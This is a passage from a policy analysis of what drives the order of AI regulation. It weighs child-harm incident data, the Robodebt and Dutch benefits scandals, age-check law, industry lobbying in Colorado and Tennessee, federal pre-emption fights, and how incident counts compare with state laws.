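One reply is that lawmakers protect children early because AI harms children often. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI in which someone under 18 was harmed or plausibly at risk. Most came from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest from two other public databases. Two researchers independently coded most of the incidents by type of harm and what went wrong, then settled their disagreements.

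Sexual harm was the largest group, at a third of the total. The team coded 316 incidents as sexualisation, such as classmates making nude pictures of a girl, and 131 as sexual exploitation, which includes trading such pictures. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Children lost rights or freedoms in many of the 135 incidents coded under autonomy. In one, near Baltimore, a school's weapons detector flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

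The order of the laws roughly matches these counts, with sexual deepfakes first and chatbots that encourage self-harm soon after. But the match is weak evidence that the harm came first and the laws followed. Jiao and colleagues say that incident reports favour events that are acute, alarming and easy to take to court, and that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produce a reportable event. Legislators learn about harms from the same newspapers and lawsuits. Lawsuits and regulators' actions can also put an event into the collection, so some incidents are recorded because of regulation. Since the collection covers only minors, it can't show whether AI harms children more often than adults.

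The coding is reliable enough to show only large differences. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on the type of harm scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80.

### Two governments that wrongly billed people on benefits

Adults on benefits are a harder test of the view than children. They are usually short of money and often ill or raising a family. In two countries, the state used software to demand money that many of them did not owe.

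From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used software to give applications a risk score, and having a nationality other than Dutch raised the score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but weren't told why a family had scored high. For years the authority also treated a small error, such as a missing signature, as grounds to reclaim a whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The software picked many of the families for checking, but the authority's harsh reading of the law ruined them. Well over a thousand of their children went into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by 2025 the state had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

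In 2020 Parliament let the tax authority drop claims that were unreasonably harsh, and in 2022 it put compensation of at least €30,000 per family into law. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality, under the existing GDPR. The government set up a public register of algorithms in December 2022, but agencies could choose whether to list theirs. The first binding rules written for such systems are in the EU's AI Act, which counts decisions on public benefits as high-risk. Those rules start in December 2027, almost seven years after the government fell. The scandal can't be the only reason for them, since the Commission published its proposal only three months after the government resigned.

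Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have earned money while claiming benefits. The person was then asked to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

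In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and it later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions by government. The government accepted the recommendation, but by the end of 2025 it had only consulted on it. From 10 December 2026, a privacy law passed in late 2024 will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computers for significant decisions.

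The same Australian parliament took about a week in November 2024 to pass a law banning under-16s from holding social media accounts.

These cases are strong evidence against the view that harm to vulnerable people in general decides the order. They are also evidence against the idea that a visible victim is enough to bring early regulation, since both countries had named victims and public inquiries. Schneider and Ingram's theory fits the cases better because it allows the public image of a group to change. They noted in 1993 that poor people can appear either as blameless or as lazy. While Robodebt was running, an Australian minister warned people on television that they might go to prison over their debts, and Dutch politicians were reacting to news reports of organised benefit fraud by Bulgarians. Schneider and Ingram also expected weak and unpopular groups to get most of their help from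 the courts. Robodebt ended through the courts, as did SyRI, another Dutch system, which searched for welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods until a court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020.

By 2021, though, the Dutch public saw the parents as victims, and binding rules on the software still didn't follow quickly. Two other reasons for the delay probably matter more. The offender was the state, and a government is slower to restrict its own departments than to restrict a chatbot company. Robodebt was also already illegal, so a minister could blame the failure to follow the rules rather than a lack of rules.

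### Whether "vulnerable" means more than "children"

Some AI laws do protect vulnerable adults. New York's first chatbot law makes companies respond to signs of suicidal thoughts in users of any age, and the bans on AI therapy protect patients, most of whom are adults. China's draft rules on companion services would have barred companies from imitating the relatives of elderly users. The EU bans AI that exploits a person's age or disability.

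Schneider and Ingram class disabled people as dependents, but no rule made to protect dependents helped them in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and one woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. A court blocked the method in 2018 because the state had not properly announced the change, so the ruling did not settle what an algorithm may decide.

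Harm to young people does not always lead to early regulation. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model that lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Students, most of them about 18, protested, and the government dropped the model's results within days. No statute on grading software followed, and five years later Britain relaxed its general rule on automated decisions.

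These cases are mostly consistent with a narrower claim. Lawmakers act early when the danger is sexual abuse or suicide and the source is a company or a stranger, and earlier still when the victim is a child. They act late when a school, an employer or a benefits office makes the decision, even if the person affected is poor, disabled or young. New York's pause on face recognition in schools is an exception. The category "vulnerable" adds little to the prediction, because a forecaster would have to know in advance which adults lawmakers will pity.

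### Age checks and lawful speech

Critics of child-safety laws argue that they often carry other aims, since few legislators dare to read them sceptically. Adam's Law is an example they could cite. *A Victory for Children*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists the law's limits on targeted advertising in children's chats, privacy protections that go "well beyond" California's general privacy law, audits reported to the attorney general, and a system for reporting incidents. Each is defensible, but a general bill with the same requirements for every chatbot would have been much harder to pass.

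The main objection concerns age checks, because a law can't treat children differently unless companies know who is a child, and finding out means checking adults too. California's governor approved AB 1043, the law on sharing users' age brackets, in the same package as the state's first chatbot law (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Adam's Law put those brackets to use in 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) describes a companion measure that denies under-16s endless feeds and autoplay, even with a parent's consent, and requires platforms to verify ages before offering those features. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the governor that the measure would amount to banning under-16s from social media, according to Lecher.

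New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features goes furthest, because it also denies those features, including a chatbot's opinions, to adults who have not proved their age. Opponents of age checks add that collecting the proof is dangerous. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained pictures of identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

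Supporters reply that asking children their age doesn't work. Jiao and colleagues, for example, want intimate role-play and companion features off by default for minors, with age checks stronger than a user's own word. Supporters also point out that AB 1043 doesn't require identity documents. Whoever sets up a phone enters an age or date of birth, and apps receive only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. This protects privacy well, but a teenager who sets up their own phone can lie. No design avoids this trade-off, because a check that is hard to fool has to collect more information about everyone.

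American courts have recently become more willing to accept age checks, within limits. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept a federal law on online pornography blocked because filters on home computers might protect children while restricting adults less. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld by 6 to 3 a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may check ages because minors have no right to that material. It therefore applied a milder test, requiring the law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, dissenting, wanted a stricter test because the law burdens adults' access to material they have a right to see.

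Age-check laws that cover more than pornography have had mixed results in court. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, though Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In December a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to verify ages, comparing it to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door.

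Most conversation with a chatbot is lawful for a 15-year-old, so the reasoning in *Paxton* doesn't carry over easily. Much may depend on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Setzer case declined to rule at that early stage that it does, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could take up the question. If later courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, New York's ban looks more open to legal challenge than Adam's Law, because the ban goes further in limiting what a chatbot may express, even to adults.

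## The view that organised interests decide the order

People who hold the fourth view say that the order of regulation depends mainly on whom the rules would burden. Even popular rules to protect children burden someone, because age checks and audits cost money. On this view, lawmakers regulate a use of AI early when those who would bear the burden are few, weak or willing, and when the rule is easy to write. People who post fake nude pictures of classmates have no trade association to lobby for them, whereas the makers of hiring software have several, as do their customers, who are employers in every legislator's district.

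Organised interests can influence laws without bribery. Many state legislators have other jobs and few staff, so they rely on outsiders to explain bills, suggest wording and testify. Virginia could cover sexual deepfakes by adding a phrase to an existing law, but a state that wants to ban biased hiring software has to define the software, the decision and the bias, then choose whether to hold the employer or the vendor responsible. Opponents can contest each of those choices.

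### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson set out the best-known version of this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). People organise when each of them has a lot at stake. A company that would lose two million dollars hires a lobbyist, while a million people who would each gain two dollars do nothing. Wilson therefore sorted regulations by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread over many people.

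| Type | Benefits | Costs | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Concentrated | Spread out | Cloned voices: musicians and record labels gain, and the public barely notices the cost |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Spread out | Concentrated | Frontier models: everyone is a little safer, and a few developers pay |
| Interest-group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | Driverless lorries: drivers keep jobs, and the companies lose their savings |
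| Majoritarian politics | Spread out | Spread out | Sexual deepfakes: anyone could be a victim, and no organised group pays for a ban |

Client politics produces laws easily, because those who benefit lobby for them and hardly anyone else gets involved. Entrepreneurial politics produces them less easily. Wilson thought such laws needed a skilled advocate who could use a scandal to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did with cars. When both sides are organised, the result is often a stalemate. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving lorries. The Teamsters union supported the bills, the industry opposed them, and the governor vetoed both bills.

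A domain can change type when lawmakers change who bears the burden of regulation. That happened to sexual deepfakes when the TAKE IT DOWN Act put duties on platforms, which do have lobbyists. Meta, Snap and other platforms still endorsed the Act.

George Stigler, whose ideas lie behind the sceptical view of licensing, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek out regulation because firms can use the state's power to win subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back rival products or keep prices up. His main test was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them. They tended to set stricter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where lorries competed best.

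Idaho's 2019 law on bail software resembles the lorry limits. Courts use this software to estimate whether an arrested person will return for trial, so that a judge can release low-risk people without bail. Companies that insure bail lose business when judges do this. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff traced how the head of the American Bail Coalition, the companies' trade group, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Supporters first presented the bill as a protection against racial bias, but a spokesman for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers opposed it, calling algorithmic bias theoretical and the existing bail system the real injustice.

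The sponsor then dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, leaving a duty to open the software's documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. A strongly Republican legislature passed it unanimously. The insurers weren't the only reason. Testimony from a civil liberties group about an earlier Idaho lawsuit over algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, also impressed legislators. The amendment is easy to miss, and Parinandi and colleagues describe the law as a ban on algorithmic bias.

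### Tennessee's voice law and Colorado's AI act

Tennessee and Colorado each passed a first-of-its-kind AI law in the spring of 2024. Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act that March. The state had protected people's names and pictures from commercial use since 1984, and the act added their voices, including AI imitations. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists signed exclusively to them.

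A year earlier, an anonymous songwriter had released a song imitating the singers Drake and The Weeknd, so the music industry had a recent example to show legislators. Labels, songwriters and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA all backed the bill. Voice-cloning software companies were young and mostly based elsewhere. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and it took effect in July 2024. That September, California followed with two laws on digital copies of performers, which SAG-AFTRA also supported.

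Colorado's act on high-risk AI systems, signed in May 2024, had a wider range of opponents. It required developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They also had to run risk programmes, assess each system's impact and notify the people affected, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state would have had to pay to comply, as well as technology companies.

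The governor signed the act with reservations. Almost immediately he, the sponsor and the attorney general, who would enforce it, signed a letter promising to change it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) names technology firms, venture capitalists and business leaders among the objectors. The opponents had won much of the argument within weeks, long before anyone sued.

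Agreeing on a replacement took two years. An attempt in the 2025 regular session failed, and so did a late effort to postpone the February 2026 start date. The governor then added the issue to an August 2025 special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) describes five days of negotiation. That Sunday, consumer groups, unions and part of the technology industry reached a tentative deal, but it collapsed on Monday over how far developers should be liable when their systems discriminate.

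The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that technology companies argued developers would leave Colorado because no other state had such a liability provision. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." Rodriguez gave up and moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. A co-sponsor, Representative Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill in protest.

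In the spring of 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have Colorado's AI Act declared unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the suit, according to KUNC (2026). Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement. The court did so in April, and the pause also covered any replacement passed that session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). By then a working group that the governor had set up, with members from business, labour and the law, had drafted a replacement. The legislature passed it in less than two weeks, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

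The new law, SB 189, drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. A business must tell people beforehand if it uses a system that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's part in it within 30 days. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

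Businesses got most of what they wanted, but opponents of the old law did not end regulation in this area. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. A coalition of unions and consumer groups called the law a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who voted for it, said it did "nowhere near enough".

Business groups kept trying to influence the law after it passed. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado's attorney general to delay any duties until at least twelve months after the final rules, and to read more narrowly when software "materially influences" a decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also objected to the draft rules for the state's new chatbot law. Banks and technology groups made similar requests,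 according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Few voters follow hearings on draft rules, so organised groups probably have more influence there than in a floor vote.

Lobbying and the unclear scope of Colorado's act, which made the act hard to defend, both help explain the state's retreat. The two causes are connected, because rules that cover many industries at once are hard to write clearly and create many opponents.

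### Companies that supported their own regulation

AI companies have supported some frontier-model laws and opposed others. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed its milder successor, SB 53, which became law. OpenAI supported the stricter Illinois law of 2026, so it was not simply backing the mildest bill available.

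The largest developers already published safety frameworks, so the laws required little new of them and bound competitors who might drop the practice. This is a more likely reason for their support than the one Stigler would suspect, a wish to burden smaller rivals, because in California, at least, the heaviest duties fall only on the largest firms. Supporting one state's text may also help them head off a harsher or conflicting one elsewhere.

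Support for one law is also weak evidence of an industry's general attitude to regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose state-by-state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

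### What the statistics can show

Three studies have looked for patterns across many states or bills. None measured lobbying, so they can test the fourth view only indirectly.

Parinandi and colleagues studied 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. For each state and year, they recorded whether the state had adopted its first AI law, and dropped the state from the data once it had. States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt one, though the evidence for both was weaker. Having a neighbour with an AI law made no detectable difference.

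The inflation result deserves little weight. The researchers used a national inflation figure, which was the same for every state in a given year, so any other national change that year could have produced the pattern. The 27 laws also included measures to promote AI or set up study committees, so adopting an "AI law" in this study often meant adopting no rule for companies.

Their second analysis covered more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 roll calls. On bills to protect consumers, Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes, at about 84 per cent against nearly 100. On other AI bills the parties did not clearly differ. But a bill that an industry has killed in committee never reaches a final vote, so the high yes vote among Republicans is less reassuring for supporters of regulation than it looks.

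*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study, followed 386 bills up to 20 October 2025 and sorted them into three themes. Bills on responsible governance, which mostly concern how government is organised and run, passed most often: 44 of 114 (38.6 per cent) became law. Bills on transparency and trust passed 15.5 per cent of the time, and bills to protect individuals passed least often. This fits the view that organised interests decide the order, since a rule for a state agency costs companies nothing. But most of the remaining bills were still pending, so the final rates will differ.

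The Brookings team also looked at which combinations of state characteristics, such as income, education and party, went with bills that had not passed. One was high income with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and the team guesses that technology companies in those states persuade legislators to stall. But the combination that explained most was a weak business environment, which the team interprets as a lack of industry experts and sponsors to push a bill forward. If that is right, the lack of an organised industry can also delay a rule. Both interpretations are speculation, because the data describe states and don't record who met with legislators.

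Jacobson and colleagues come closest to observing the lobbying directly. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the passage of regulation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators surveyed wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. But when asked whom to listen to, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

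On their account, AI became a partisan issue when a bill touched a subject on which the parties already disagreed, especially race, or went beyond notice and consent. Illinois's 2019 law on video interviews passed its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, a block of Republicans voted against a proposal that some employers report the race of applicants, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

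Two Colorado bills show how much depends on who takes part. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against a bill on algorithms in insurance or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill restricting face recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade group and one from the face recognition company Clearview AI. That bill passed with some Republican votes.

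The survey had a response rate of about 2 per cent. The research covered only laws that had passed, so it can't show how lobbying stops a bill, and it predates ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues expect the openings they found to shrink as AI developers learn to lobby in every state. In any case, the 2021 insurance law counts against the fourth view, because the organised side lost.

### The fight over overriding state laws

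Since 2025 the largest companies have put much of their effort into *pre-emption*, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A single act of Congress would override dozens of state laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

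In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for states that wanted extra federal broadband money. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws or feared for the broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likeness, the subject of her state's ELVIS Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that she abandoned the deal in less than a day.

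The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clearly lost. Still, the companies had the support of the White House and the House, and they lost to another organised group, state officials, who stood to lose power as they had when Congress considered its bill on self-driving cars.

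Congressional leaders tried again that autumn, with the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI act. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed that act by then.

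The privacy group EPIC has argued at each stage that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By late November, no attempt to override state laws had become a statute, and a sponsor wanted the leading bill to leave stricter state laws standing.

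The exemptions that negotiators offered help show which state laws have powerful supporters. The 2025 compromise exempted laws on children and on likeness. Trump's executive order told officials to exempt child safety laws from the national law they were to propose. Neither exempted laws against biased decisions in hiring or lending, and the order criticised Colorado's by name. People harmed by such decisions rarely know it or meet one another, so no group comparable to the record labels or the parents' groups represents them.

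### Why companies lost on chatbots

The regulation of companion chatbots seems to contradict the fourth view. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the richest companies in the world, and they lobbied hard. Tech Oversight California, a campaign group, estimated that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months of 2025 lobbying against the state's AI child-safety bills. The chatbot laws still spread quickly and became stricter.

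A defender of this view can point out that the companies at first won a mild law and a veto of the stricter bill in California, and then began to bargain. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been preparing rival California ballot measures on children and AI, agreed to back a joint one, and OpenAI later supported Adam's Law. A large company can afford age checks and audits more easily than a small companion app can, which is the kind of advantage Stigler had in mind. On this account, there were few chatbot companies, and by 2026 the biggest was willing to accept regulation.

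That reply fits part of the record, but it makes the view too easy to defend, because a blocked law can always be explained by a company's power and a passed law by its willingness. OpenAI's willingness also came after a bereaved family had sued it and California's Senate had shown how it would vote on such bills. A company that supports a law it can no longer stop has not decided when the law arrives, though it may have influenced the details.

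A fairer test is to count in advance how many organised businesses a rule would bind. Laws on sexual deepfakes at first bound almost none, laws on frontier models bind a handful, chatbot laws bind more, and rules on hiring software bind thousands of employers. That ranking roughly matches how easily the laws have passed since 2019. It matches the dates of the first rules less well, since Illinois regulated video interviews six years before any state regulated companion chatbots or frontier models. But that early law required little more than notice and consent from employers.

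## Where the four explanations disagree, and which fits the record

Most early AI laws fit more than one of the four explanations, so counting examples for each does little to show which is right. The explanations make opposite predictions on a few points, and the best evidence on those comes from comparing pairs of AI uses that are alike in most respects except the one in dispute.

### Whether an injury has to come first

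If visible victims determine which uses of AI are regulated first, we would expect lawmakers to regulate a use only after it has hurt someone. The other three explanations allow them to act earlier.

Sexual and election deepfakes are similar cases. People make both with the same kind of software, both got their first state law in 2019, and no industry fought either law. But only sexual deepfakes had known victims. News reports had named actresses whose faces appeared in pornographic videos, while no deceptive AI video was known to have affected an American vote. Ten states had a law on sexual deepfakes by 2023, and ten had one on election deepfakes by 2024. States therefore did not need known victims to pass a law. Victims seem to have brought laws about a year sooner, but the counts of states are rough enough that they may have made no difference to the timing.

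Election deepfakes later had an event of their own in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the primary. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) includes the lawsuit over those calls in its study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI. The tenth state passed its election law in 2024 as well. The filing dates of the 2024 bills would show how much the calls mattered, since the calls can't have prompted a bill filed before them, though they might have helped it pass.

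### Whether an existing regulator speeds or delays a new law

Therapy and companion chatbots overlap so much that the same product can be both. Each got its first state law in the first half of 2025. Every state already licensed therapists, but none licensed companions. By September 2026 twelve states had companion laws, and two months later Ruder listed only seven therapy bans. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that the licensing boards slowed new legislation.

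The gap shrinks on a broader count. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) has an April 2026 map that includes Idaho and Utah, which aren't on Ruder's list. Together the two sources name nine states, and Nebraska's clause against chatbots that pose as professionals would make ten. Companion laws also overlap with these laws, since Tobey and colleagues found that they commonly include rules against misrepresenting licensed services. On this count, the two uses reached ten states in the same year, and the regulator made no visible difference.

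A good test would compare states whose licensing boards have acted against a chatbot under existing law with states whose boards haven't. If existing powers make new laws unnecessary, the first group should pass fewer of them. Pennsylvania, whose medical board sued the company behind Character.AI, is the clearest case so far, but one state isn't enough to show a pattern.

### Whether children matter in themselves

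Laws that protect children may pass because lawmakers care more about children, or because hardly anyone is willing to organise against such laws. Comparing companion chatbots with frontier models helps to distinguish these explanations. Many of the same companies make both, neither had a regulator, and both got their first state laws in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against early bills on both. Only chatbots had child victims, and by late 2026 twelve states had chatbot laws and three had frontier model laws.

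This suggests that child victims matter even when the opposition is strong. But the chatbot cases also had named victims, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the victims being children from the effect of their deaths being well documented. States also have less reason to copy a frontier AI law, because California's already covers several of the biggest developers.

McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have tried to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. MultiState finds that most of the enacted laws exempt tools such as virtual assistants, customer service bots and AI features inside video games. Several states have even narrower laws, which cover only chatbots that ask personal or emotional questions unprompted. Child victims probably explain why legislatures passed these laws,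 and organised interests explain a good deal about which products the laws cover.

Writing a model bill does not guarantee that it passes. Workday, the hiring software company that Derek Mobley sued, reportedly promoted one on automated decisions. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025) compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills with that text and counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences. Three bills from 2023, five from 2024 and one from the first months of 2025 met that standard. Critics attacked the Workday text in 2024, which may explain the drop. Only about seven states have laws on AI in hiring. Legislators could oppose these bills without fear of appearing to vote against children.

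The drafts of the chatbot bills could provide more evidence for choosing between the explanations. Some of the enacted laws mainly protect minors. For example, four states require chatbots to remind only minors every three hours that they are talking to AI, while five require the reminder for all users. If lobbyists persuaded legislators to remove adults from such clauses but failed to get children removed, the victim's age must matter in itself, because the companies and the bills were the same.

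### Whether the amount of harm decides

A simpler explanation than any of the four is that lawmakers regulate whatever does the most harm. This can be roughly tested with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and misuse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the database's incidents involving self-driving cars and deepfakes. Yu and Hutson counted other kinds and compared them with court opinions. The test is rough because the counts stop at different dates between February 2025 and April 2026, and the categories only roughly match the domains of state law.

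| Kind of harm | Incidents | Federal court opinions | State laws in the closest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of all kinds | 296 | No separate count | Ten states by 2023 (sexual) and 2024 (election) |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 | 22 | About seven states on hiring in 2026 |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 43 | Ten states on police face recognition by about 2022 |
| Self-driving cars | 75 | Very few | Ten states by about 2017 |
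| Copyright, patents and trade secrets | 2 in the nearest category | 135 | None; mostly a federal matter |

The order of regulation hasn't followed the amount of harm. If it had, discrimination would have been regulated well before self-driving cars, because the database has about twice as many incidents of it. Yet ten states had laws on self-driving cars by about 2017, and fewer than ten have laws on hiring software even now. Deepfakes would also have been regulated before cars if harm decided the order.

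The first laws mostly came before there was much harm to count. Nevada made its rules for self-driving cars in 2011, and Abraham and colleagues' record of car incidents begins in 2014. Reported deepfake incidents stayed near zero until 2022 and surged in 2023, four years after Virginia and Texas passed deepfake laws. The amount of harm fits the later spread of laws between states better, since sexual deepfake laws reached their tenth state in 2023.

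Court cases are a worse guide. Of the 559 opinions, 217 concern lawyers or litigants who used AI in a court case, such as by filing invented citations. Of the other 342, intellectual property accounts for 135 and consumer protection for 86. Yu and Hutson conclude that the cases depend less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Illinois, for example, lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, and privacy was at issue in 23 of the 25 opinions on face recognition and similar systems. Many lawsuits in an area may therefore mean that existing law already works there.

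The incident counts have a different problem because they measure news coverage. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the database with a fuller record. From 2019 to early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20.

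In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a few people submit many of the reports, nearly all from English-language media. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system used by police, partly because a small team of editors took an interest in it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) suspect that people overreport deepfake impersonation because it is sensational and easy to understand. They also note that slow harms are neglected, as did the study of incidents involving children. Companies could fill some of the gaps but seldom do. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found that outsiders such as journalists, users and courts brought to light 456 of the 480 incidents they sampled.

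Nobody has counted the job applicants who never found out that software had wrongly rejected them. A close match between recorded incidents and laws would therefore support the visible-victim view at least as well as the view that harm itself decides which uses are regulated first.

### Counting pairs

The ten American domains allow a crude test that anyone can repeat. The table codes each of them on four features.

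A domain has a named victim if national news identified someone harmed before the first binding rule. It has an existing regulator if an agency already supervised that activity. Police and prosecutors don't count, because they have authority over almost everything. The last column is "yes" if no trade group or large company openly opposed the early laws.

| Domain | Tenth state | Named victim | Existing regulator | Mainly child victims | No industry opponent |
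|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 2017 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Police face recognition | 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Election deepfakes | 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companion chatbots | 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Insurance and health claims | Not yet | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hiring software | Not yet | No | Yes | No | No |
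| Therapy chatbots | Not yet | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier models | Not yet | No | No | No | No |
| Pricing algorithms | Not yet | No | No | No | No |

The test for each feature compares every pair of domains in which only one has it, to see which domain reached ten states first. A domain still short of ten counts as later than one that got there, and pairs in which both are short are excluded. If a feature is unrelated to the order, the domain that has it should come first in about half the pairs.

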